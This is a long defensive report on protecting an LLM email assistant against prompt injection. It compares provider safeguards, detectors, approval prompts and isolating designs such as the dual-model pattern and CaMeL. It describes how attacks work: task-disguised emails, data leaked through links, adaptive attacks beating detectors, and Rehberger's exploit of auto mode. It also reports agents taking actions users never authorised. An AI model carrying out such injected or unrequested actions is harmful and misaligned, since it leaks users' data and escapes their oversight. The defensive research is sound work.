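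The 17% is also imprecise, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. In all 52 cases, the agent was trying to help and went further than the user had authorised; none was an attack. Anthropic tuned the classifier on that kind of behaviour, and argues that blocking an action works whatever caused the action.

People may miss more dangerous commands than the classifier does. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while the classifier caught 89%. Paid testers have less to lose than engineers working on their own systems, so careful users may catch more than the testers did. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

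### Do the two layers fail independently?

In browser tests, probes and the action classifier together stopped almost every attack. In the July tests, they reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack on Opus 4.8 from 81 of 129 to one. In the September tests, which used 110 scenarios, they reduced the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 2.64% of attempts to zero, although zero successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. One attack succeeded against Fable 5 with auto mode on, after the session had fallen back to Opus 4.8.

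Anthropic's July card attributes the result to the probes acting on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions, "so that the two layers fail independently". Acting at different points doesn't guarantee that the layers' failures are statistically independent, and how much protection they give together depends partly on whether they are.

Take all the attacks that would succeed without safeguards. Suppose that a share *a* of them gets past the probe and a share *b* would get past the classifier. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

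*a* × *b*

If the same attacks tend to defeat both layers, the share can be as high as the smaller of *a* and *b*.

Anthropic hasn't published an auto mode result for coding, but its other figures give an idea of how much it matters whether the probes and the classifier miss the same attacks. With the stronger Shade attacking Fable 5.1, about 22.5% of the successes remained after Anthropic added probes. Suppose the classifier would miss 5.7% of the original successes, as it did with the synthetic attempts to send data out. If the two layers failed independently, about 1.3% of the original successes (0.225 × 0.057) would get through both, reducing the unprotected rate of 56.87% to about 0.7%. If the probes missed every attack that the classifier missed, 5.7% would get through, and the rate would be about 3.2%. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives 1.0% and 5.2%. These aren't forecasts, because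 the 5.7% comes from different attacks, but assuming independence could understate the risk by a factor of four or five.

The browser results don't show whether both layers contribute. On Opus 4.8, one attempt out of about 400 still succeeded. Two independent layers that each missed 5% of attacks would produce that result, but so would an excellent classifier paired with a useless probe. Anthropic would have to publish results for each layer alone on the same attacks to show which explanation is right.

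The probe and the model may fail on some of the same attacks. The probe removed 80% of successful attacks against Opus 5 but at most 19% against Sonnet 5. If its failures were unrelated to the model's, it should remove about the same share for every model. The attacks subtle enough to work on Sonnet 5 may also be the ones the probe misses, or Sonnet 5 may respond less to the probe's warnings. In either case, a developer can't estimate the combined protection by multiplying the separate rates.

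An email disguised as part of the user's task could get past both of Anthropic's layers. In OpenAI's example, the user had asked for research on emails about a new employee process, and the attack presented itself as part of that process. Such an email would contain little for a probe to flag, and a classifier that compares the resulting action with the user's request could misclassify the action as what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that an injection that hijacks the main agent could also get past the classifier, though it considers defeating both layers much harder than defeating one.

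The tests also favoured the defence in that Anthropic doesn't report anyone revising the browser attacks to get past auto mode, as a determined attacker would.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run hostile code on the user's machine with auto mode on. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. With so few runs, three successes in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

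A third-party evaluation commissioned by Anthropic found a 0.00% rate for the same model in auto mode, over 72 scenarios run ten times each. The two results don't conflict, because those scenarios didn't include Rehberger's attack.

Rehberger's result isn't a clean test of the probe. Three days after his first post, Willison accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website, so this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense. The result is better evidence about the classifier, which approved a series of steps that each looked reasonable. In a few runs, the classifier then blocked the agent's attempt to stop the hostile program.

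### Confirmations and link checks in ChatGPT

OpenAI puts more weight on what an attacker can do after fooling the model. It looks for a "source" (a way to influence the agent) combined with a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Its policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't silently take potentially dangerous actions or transmit potentially sensitive information.

Safe Url applies this policy to links. It is designed to detect when information the assistant learned in a conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI uses Safe Url for page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and for searches and page visits in Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs in Canvas and Apps operate in a sandbox that detects unexpected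 communications and asks the user for consent.

Showing the user the data a link would send is better than only asking whether to open it. Seeing a contract's text in the web address gives them a reason to stop, so they don't have to guess from the website's name alone.

OpenAI's March 2026 post doesn't include a rate for how often Safe Url catches a leak. In a separate post on link safety, OpenAI says the aim is to stop the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself when it fetches something. OpenAI adds that this doesn't make the page trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

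For the email assistant, a check of this kind would cover the supplier's attachment that puts other suppliers' prices into an image URL. It wouldn't cover the reply that carries a contract to a stranger, because that data leaves in an email rather than a URL. It also wouldn't stop the assistant from deleting unread mail.

### What comes with the API

A model called through the API includes all the protections the provider has trained into it. The firm has to check whether it gets any others. Anthropic says that it runs probes "across many of our products", and that auto mode is the default in Claude Code and available in every product that uses its Chrome connectors. Neither its July card nor its September card says whether a customer who calls the model directly gets the probes. The firm should assume that it doesn't get them unless Anthropic confirms in writing that it does.

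Some protections came with particular API tools in 2025. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the company automatically ran classifiers for customers who used its computer-use tool, and the model would ask for confirmation when they detected a suspected injection in a screenshot. OpenAI's computer-use tool returned safety warnings that the developer's harness had to handle, and Google's could mark an action as needing the user's approval. The email assistant would have got none of these protections, because it reads and sends mail through tools the firm built.

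Microsoft and Google also sell detectors as part of their cloud services. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor can both screen text for injections, but the developer has to set them up and decide what text to send through them.

The entries marked 2025 in this table may have changed, so the firm should check them against the current documentation for the exact model and service it buys.

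| Provider | Part of the model | Through the API or cloud service | In the provider's own products | What it tells developers to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training against injection | Classifiers on screenshots with its computer-use tool (2025); probes for other uses unconfirmed | Probes in many products; auto mode in Claude Code and products with Chrome connectors | Keep careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure |
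| OpenAI | Instruction ranking and adversarial training | Warnings from its computer-use tool, which the harness must handle (2025) | Safe Url in Atlas and Deep Research; sandboxes for Canvas and Apps | Build the controls that a human in the same job would have |
| Google | Adversarial training since Gemini 2.5 | Model Armor as an option; approval requests from its computer-use model (2025) | Content classifiers, removal of suspicious links and confirmations in Gemini (2025) | Get the user's approval when the computer-use model asks for it (2025) |
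| Microsoft | Depends on whose model the customer chooses | Prompt Shields as an option (2025) | Detection and blocks on known ways of leaking data in Copilot (2025) | Mark untrusted text, and limit what a successful injection could reach (2025) |

The last column lists a lot of work for the developer. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says using one isn't always feasible or cost-effective. A firm that chooses a cheaper model to sort its mail therefore has more reason to build the controls OpenAI recommends.

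According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic recommends that developers on the API add safeguards comparable to those on claude.ai, its chat service. This advice concerns harmful requests from users, which Anthropic's models handle better with claude.ai's standing instructions than without them. This confirms that the same model can behave differently in the API and the finished product, but it doesn't show that those instructions help against prompt injection.

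### Why a product's figure stays with the product

Fable 5.1's browser result of zero was measured with thinking on and effort set to high, in the Claude Cowork harness, with the probes and the action classifier running. A firm that buys only the model doesn't get the harness, the probes or the classifier, and may run the model with different settings. The closest published browser result for that firm is the 2.64% measured without safeguards, though that too comes from a harness the firm doesn't use.

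A sales page describing the email assistant as "built on a model with a 0% attack success rate" would therefore be misleading. The page could accurately say that Anthropic measured a rate of 2.64% in browser tasks for the model without safeguards, and then give a figure from the firm's own tests.

The firm couldn't assume Anthropic's number would apply to a similar classifier it built itself, either. Anthropic's classifier has more than 20 default rules about what to block, and by default it treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. An email assistant has no repository, and nearly everyone it writes to is an outsider. The firm would have to write its own rules about who may receive what, and those rules would have their own rates of misses and false alarms.

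The provider's figure can also go out of date when the safeguards change. For an earlier version of its Chrome extension, Anthropic published results for each model under three conditions: without safeguards, with the safeguards from the extension's first launch, and with improved safeguards. A buyer who quotes a rate measured with safeguards should record their version as well as the model.

A firm whose engineers use Claude Code gets probes and auto mode for that work, though it should check the settings on its plan. According to Hyrax, the August change made auto mode the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. None of that protection applies to the email assistant those engineers are building.

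## Filters and approval steps that developers can add

The firm with the email assistant can add protections without changing the model or redesigning the application. It can mark untrusted text, run a detector over incoming mail, check what the assistant is about to send or display, and ask the user to approve certain actions. Each makes a successful injection less likely, but none rules it out.

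### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes how untrusted content looks to the model. In the simplest version, the harness puts a marker before and after every tool result, and the standing instructions tell the model not to follow any instructions between the markers. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a paper based on a public challenge to attack an email assistant, includes a typical set-up in which the harness wraps the user's request in one labelled block and the retrieved emails in another, and tells the model to take instructions only from the first. Another version also inserts a fixed string between the words of each email, so that untrusted text is recognisable throughout.

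A related method repeats the user's request after each tool result. According to *RAISED* (2026), neither method needs extra training or a second model, though repeating the request makes the input longer each time the agent uses a tool.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) compares both methods with a detector. The table gives results for two open models. Attack success is the share of test cases where the attack worked, and the task columns give the share of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack.

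| Defence | gpt-oss-120b, attack success | gpt-oss-120b, tasks | Qwen3-32B, attack success | Qwen3-32B, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 61.9% | 29.8% | 83.5% |
| Markers | 23.3% | 70.1% | 25.1% | 80.4% |
| Repeated request | 14.8% | 69.1% | 16.9% | 77.3% |
| Detector | 4.1% | 39.2% | 6.3% | 37.1% |

Markers had almost no downside here, but they did little to stop attacks. Repeating the request nearly halved attack success. The detector stopped most attacks, but with it Qwen3-32B completed fewer than half as many tasks.

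Markers did better in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on tasks where they were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 58.2% of runs. Markers lowered that to 25.7%, and explicit warnings against injected instructions lowered it to 14.3%. Two general-purpose safety classifiers lowered it only to about 44%. The warnings raised completion of legitimate tasks by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini but reduced it by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. A firm that adds such a warning should therefore rerun its ordinary tasks as well as its attack tests.

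No marking guarantees protection by itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this for any marking from which the original text can be recovered. For every model that follows instructions in an unmarked email, there is a possible model that follows them in the same way when the email is marked. The same application can therefore be safe with one model and leak data with another, so the developer can't tell from the application's design whether it is safe.

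### Running a detector on incoming text

A detector is a classifier, usually small, that scores each tool result before the main model reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the harness drops the text or stops and asks a person. Developers can download many such detectors and add them without changing the model. Some providers also run injection probes on their own products.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without a model or an attacker, so every result was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted known attacks in the same places. The table shows four of the detectors. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and chat tools, and BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code questions.

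| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

The false alarm figures use each detector's default threshold. For the last two columns, Liu set the threshold so that 1% of harmless texts would trigger an alarm. PIGuard raised one of its false alarms on a banking tool's message confirming a password change. Because a task usually involves several tool results and a single false alarm stops the task, a false alarm rate of 30% per result can stop more than half of all tasks.

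PIGuard's two catch rates differ so much because its training data included complete BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs' training data was agent-style text and did not overlap with any of the benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training data, so a high benchmark score may not carry over to the firm's mail. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails, so a test on plain emails would not have revealed its false alarms on tool results. The firm should therefore test detectors on emails formatted exactly as its harness passes them to the model.

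Detectors can also fail for mundane reasons. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a guardrail whose answers were sometimes cut off before it reached a verdict. The surrounding software treated those cases as harmless, but they tended to be attacks, so the detection rate fell to 55%. Software that relies on a detector should treat a missing verdict as an alarm.

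Filters also add delay. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out that a fast filter has to use a less capable model, which may miss an injection that the main model can understand and follow. A filter as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, those that worked on the text were cheap but weak against sophisticated attacks. Some that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much as running the agent undefended.

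### False alarms on 100,000 emails a day

Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections, because most emails aren't attacks. As an invented example, suppose a company's assistant receives 100,000 emails a day and 10 of them carry an attack. The detector flags 1% of harmless emails and catches 80% of attacks.

| | Carries an attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 1,000 |
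| Let through | 2 | 98,990 |

The share of alarms that are real is

*c* × *a* / (*c* × *a* + *f* × *h*)

where *c* is the share of attacks caught, *a* the number of attacks, *f* the false alarm rate and *h* the number of harmless emails. Here that is 8 ÷ 1,008, or about 0.8%. A detector that caught all 10 attacks would barely improve it, to 1%. If someone spends a minute on each alarm, the company pays for almost 17 hours of checking a day, and two attacks still get through.

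If 2,000 users handled the alarms instead, each would get a false alarm about every two days and a real one about every 250 days. A typical user would have dismissed about 125 false ones before a real one arrived.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.008%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reviews work that treats a very low false alarm rate as a primary requirement for the same reason. Most public tests are too small to demonstrate such a low rate. Horizon-Labs flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo results, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, or roughly 900 false alarms a day in this example. On the other agent benchmark, it flagged 0.7%. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.008%, the company would need to run the filter on about 37,500 harmless emails without a false alarm. It receives that many in under half a day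 and would only have to examine the ones flagged.

The harm from false alarms also depends on what the harness does with a flagged email. If it deletes the email, the company loses 1,000 legitimate messages a day. If it still summarises the email but holds any reply for approval, most false alarms do no harm, because most emails don't lead to a reply.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Most of these results come from tests with fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks. The attackers included automated methods with large computing budgets and, for some of the defences, more than 500 people in a competition with prizes.

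The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defenses, but adaptive attacks raised most of those rates above 90%. Markers and repeated requests had kept the success rate of fixed attacks as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded in over 95% of test cases. Adaptive attacks bypassed three of the four detectors in more than 90% of cases and the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. Competition participants beat every challenge.

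Those attackers had help that a stranger writing to a private mailbox wouldn't have. For example, the automated method received the detector's confidence score after each try. But anyone can download a public detector and see its scores, so the firm can't count on keeping them secret.

Nasr and colleagues consider detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attacks. Red Hat compares filters to web application firewalls, which catch known attacks on websites but don't make an insecure site secure. Most of the malicious text in Google's scan of the web was crude, which is a good reason to have a filter, but having one doesn't justify letting the assistant do something more dangerous.

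A filter might also force attackers to make more attempts, but the competition gives mixed evidence. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request, and treats a tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. In one scenario, it cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking from 11.1% to 0.4%, so an attacker would need about 28 times as many tries. For one version of GPT-5, though, the share rose slightly. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with the detector Prompt Guard 2 than without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part or how much practice they had, but the result doesn't show that the detector slowed them down.

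### Checking replies and links

An output check runs after the model has read the untrusted text and examines what the assistant is about to send or display. For the email assistant, it could check each outgoing message for confidential material or unexpected recipients.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a system that combines input filters with a check on the model's response. The full system wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, often because they contained instruction-like language, as technical manuals do. The response check helped because it could clear texts the input filter had flagged if they hadn't changed the model's behaviour. The model kept 94.3% of its performance on general knowledge and question-answering tests. Those tests don't involve actions such as sending or deleting emails, so the performance loss for an email assistant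 could be different.

The best recent figures on how much checking actions helps come from providers' coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an outside evaluation of OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its automatic review was on. Anthropic commissioned the test of its competitor, and OpenAI has since updated the review feature.

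Such a check needs information about the destination. Anthropic reduced its action classifier's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. An email company could give its check the user's address book and the list of people already in the conversation.

Links and images are easier to check, because ordinary code can do it without a model's judgement. The harness can refuse to load remote images in a summary and display links as plain text. If users need working links, it can allow only addresses copied exactly from an email that the assistant has read. The sender wrote those before the assistant saw the mailbox, so they can't contain data from it. The harness should still wait for the user to click, because if software opened links automatically, the choice of which ones to open could leak information,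 as in the attack on Claude's memory. Under this rule, the assistant can't create useful links, such as one that opens a new calendar entry.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

A human approval step holds a tool call until the user allows it. It can stop a harmful action even when the model, the detector and the output check have all failed, but only if the user reads the approval request.

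Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's study with paid testers is better evidence. The testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing approval prompts with its own classifier, but independent studies support the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who review code changes written by AI agents. As reviewers of GitHub Copilot's changes gained experience, their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points. People who reviewed several agents became more lenient with most of them by similar amounts, so habit is a more likely explanation than an improvement in one agent's code.

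Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Interviewees described approving requests without much thought because a prompt looked familiar or a deadline was close. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105, with automatic approval playing a part in 80 of those and uninformative prompts in 31. If a prompt only names a script, for instance, the user can't tell what the script will do.

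Being careful in general doesn't seem to stop people from approving an agent's actions without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't, so warning users is unlikely to be enough.

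The study closest to the email assistant is by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. It involved 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. There were three set-ups:

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Total time |
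|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the user for doubtful actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Rules that the user wrote in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

Reducing the number of prompts saved some time but didn't make people stricter. The rules helped least, partly because participants chose "ask me" for 81% of them and then approved most of the resulting requests. Participants who decided on every action themselves also wrongly blocked about 6% of the actions their task required.

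The unrequested actions in Yan's study came from the assistant's own initiative, not from an injection, and nothing real was at stake. But many of them looked helpful, and 88% of participants who were asked about every action approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Users could also approve an injected action that resembles part of their task, even if they read the approval request in full.

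### Which actions deserve a prompt, and what it should show

Salerno and colleagues found that people judge a request by its possible consequences, whether they can undo it, and whether it fits the task. An approval prompt should give them those facts, which "Allow send_email?" does not. For an outgoing message, the user needs to see every recipient, the full text and the attachments, with a note if the user has never written to one of the addresses.

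The harness should build this display from the tool call itself, because a model that has followed an injection may describe its action misleadingly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. They caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw a card built from the actual call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study had no human participants, so it shows that the card contains the necessary information but not that a busy person would notice it.

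For the email assistant, prompts could be divided like this:

| Action | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Search, summarise or write a draft | Goes ahead |
| Archive a message or move it to a recoverable bin | Goes ahead and offers an undo button |
| Send routine replies to known correspondents | Shows all the drafts together for one review |
| Write to a new address, attach a file or mention payment details | Asks separately and shows the complete message |
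| Delete permanently, or change forwarding and other settings | Asks separately and says that the user can't undo it |

The first two rows keep approval prompts rare, so users are more likely to pay attention to the prompts in the last two. Messages to known correspondents still need a review because an injected instruction could make the application send a customer a false payment request in the user's name.

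Developers can also ask users to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among designs already in use, along with prompts that appear only when an agent tries to leave its sandbox. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans more for poor engineering than for danger, but they at least seem to read them. Approving a plan before the assistant opens the mail doesn't protect against actions that an injection adds later, unless the harness also keeps the assistant to that plan.

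Developers should be cautious about turning past approvals into permanent permission. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or time pressure. Any "always allow" button should cover something narrow, such as replies to one colleague without attachments. A refusal should apply broadly, because an agent that can't do something one way often looks for another. A user who stops the assistant from emailing a contract should be able to say that the contract must not leave the mailbox at all.

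## Architectures that keep untrusted content from choosing actions

Detectors and approval prompts don't change the assistant's basic design, in which one model reads a stranger's email and then, with that email still in its input, decides which tool to call next. A developer can instead take that decision away from the model that reads the email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once a model has read untrusted content, it must be impossible for that content to trigger a consequential action, such as sending, deleting or paying. The model's output must also be harmless, since a summary can contain a link that leaks data.

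Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees of this kind. They think an application with a narrow job can offer them if its developer accepts limits on what it can do. The firm's email assistant has a fairly narrow job.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models and a piece of ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and has the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the developer assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment". The ordinary software, called the controller, carries out actions and passes material between the two. A request to summarise the latest email goes like this:

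1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it under a name, such as EMAIL.
3. The controller does so, but tells the privileged model only that EMAIL is ready.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of EMAIL.
5. The controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as SUMMARY.
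6. The privileged model tells the controller to display SUMMARY to the user, without having seen a word of it.

If the email contains a request for a contract from elsewhere in the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads that request. That model cannot open the contract or send anything, but it can still write a bad summary.

The protection depends on keeping free text away from the privileged model. The controller may pass on an answer directly only when it can check the answer completely, for example when the answer has to be one label from a fixed list. Willison worried that developers would eventually add a feature that accidentally let untrusted text through. He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also can't stop a misleading summary from persuading a user to paste private text into a stranger's website.

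### Six designs for the email assistant

Willison's design is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe.

In an action selector, the model only translates the user's request into a choice from a fixed menu of actions. The harness carries out the action without showing the model the result.

In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted content, and the harness blocks any call that isn't on the list. For "send today's schedule to my boss", the list would be one calendar lookup and one email to the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add another email, but it can change what the boss receives.

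In map-reduce, named after a method of processing large datasets in pieces, the harness gives each email to a separate model without tools. That model answers in a narrow format, such as yes or no to "is this an invoice?". Ordinary code then combines the answers, or the harness checks that they contain nothing outside that format and passes them to a second model to combine.

The dual-model pattern is Willison's. Code-then-execute goes further and has the planning model write a program, which can include loops and conditions.

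Context minimisation removes the user's words from the model's context once they are no longer needed. A car dealer's chatbot, for instance, could turn a customer's message into a database query, discard the message, and write its answer from the results alone. Discarding the message would remove any demand for a large discount before the model quoted a price.

| Design | What the email assistant could do | What it would give up | What a hostile email could still do |
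|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Archive newsletters or open a folder on request | Summaries, and anything else for which a model has to read mail | Nothing through the model |
| Plan-then-execute | Send the day's schedule to a named person | Steps that the model didn't list in advance | Change the message, or any recipient or search term that comes from the mail |
| Map-reduce | Sort mail or collect this month's invoices | Judgements that need several emails read together | Get itself filed wrongly |
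| Dual model | Summarise mail and draft replies | Planning that takes account of what the mail contains | Falsify the summary or the draft |
| Code-then-execute | The same, with loops and conditions | Steps that the program didn't provide for | Falsify values, or affect which part of the program runs |
| Context minimisation | Answer from search results after discarding the request | Answers that reflect the user's exact wording | Whatever it could do before, since this design guards against text in the user's request |

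For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, the paper considers plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and dual-model designs. In most cases, according to the paper, these should make the assistant only slightly less useful, because incoming mail should rarely determine which actions it takes. The paper also warns that an attacker can still influence the details of the actions when their sequence is fixed. For example, if the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email and the plan includes a mailbox search, the email could influence what the assistant searches for and what it puts in the reply.

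The paper recommends combining patterns, which the firm could do for its original request to summarise the morning's mail and briefly answer anything routine. The harness could give each email to a separate model without tools, which would return a summary, a yes or no on whether the message is routine, and a short draft. Ordinary code would address each draft to the original sender and show the user all the drafts for one review. A stranger who asked for the contract might get a polite reply but couldn't get the contract, because the model that wrote the reply would have received only the stranger's email.

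### CaMeL and the labels on values

Willison's design has a gap. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and anyone who can write in the notes could put a different one there. The privileged model would then follow its plan and send the document to the wrong person.

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) identified this gap and introduced CaMeL, a system to close it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison accepted the criticism and called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

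CaMeL keeps the two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs line by line. The planning model writes its plan in a restricted version of Python. As the interpreter runs the plan, it labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy.

Suppose a user of the email assistant asks it to send the firm's price list to the address given in the latest email. The planning model might write:

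```
email   = latest_email()
address = ask_reader("Which address should we use?", email, type=EmailAddress)
prices  = find_file("price list")
send_email(to=address, attachment=prices)
```

1. The planning model writes all four lines from the user's request and the tool descriptions. It never sees the email.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and labels the email as coming from an outside sender.
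3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter rejects anything that doesn't have the form of an email address, and labels the result as derived from the email.
4. The interpreter fetches the price list and labels it with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the policy. If the firm already trusts this address and its owner may read the price list, the email goes out. Otherwise the assistant shows the address to the user and asks.

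An instruction in the email to delete the inbox would have no effect, because the program contains no line that deletes anything. A false address would reach the last line, where its label would make the system ask the user or refuse. Neither defence depends on recognising the email as suspicious, so an attacker gains little by rewording it.

Dividing the work this way can also protect privacy. Planning needs a capable model, but finding an address in an email doesn't, so the firm could plan with a large model from an outside provider and read the mail with a small model on its own machines. The provider would then never receive the mail.

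Writing the policies is harder. According to the CaMeL paper, users have to specify and maintain them, and Willison doubted that ordinary users could. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, show how a sensible rule can be both too strict and too loose. One of CaMeL's policies for the AgentDojo benchmark allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user's own request. That blocks "pay the bill from this supplier" when the account details are in the supplier's invoice. But if the user asks to pay Joe back for flowers and the assistant looks up the price online, an attacker who controls the web page can raise the amount, because the rule covers only the recipient. Developers can also use rules and labels of this kind without a separate planner.

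### What CaMeL stops, and what it costs

Most published results for CaMeL come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks with simulated tools and some of the tool results contain injected instructions. It measures the attack success rate and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes.

| Set of tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations |
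|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack (team chat and web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, the agent completed 61.9% of the tasks (60) and 41.5% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of the tasks (30). Hu and colleagues had cut the planner's retries from ten to three to save computation. They put the completion rate in CaMeL's own paper at about 35%, which is still far below 61.9%.

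Few firms would ship an assistant that fails at half of the tasks it used to complete. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones seem to lose less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to systems in which one agent assigns work to several others. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

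A developer can avoid some of the loss by fully describing the output format of every tool, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did. The planning model needs these descriptions because it has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. The developer writes them only once, and the email assistant has only a handful of tools.

The same study measured security on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among specialised agents. It set no policies, so the results show how well fixed plans protect without checks on labels. Each percentage is the share of 949 test cases in which the attack succeeded.

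| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

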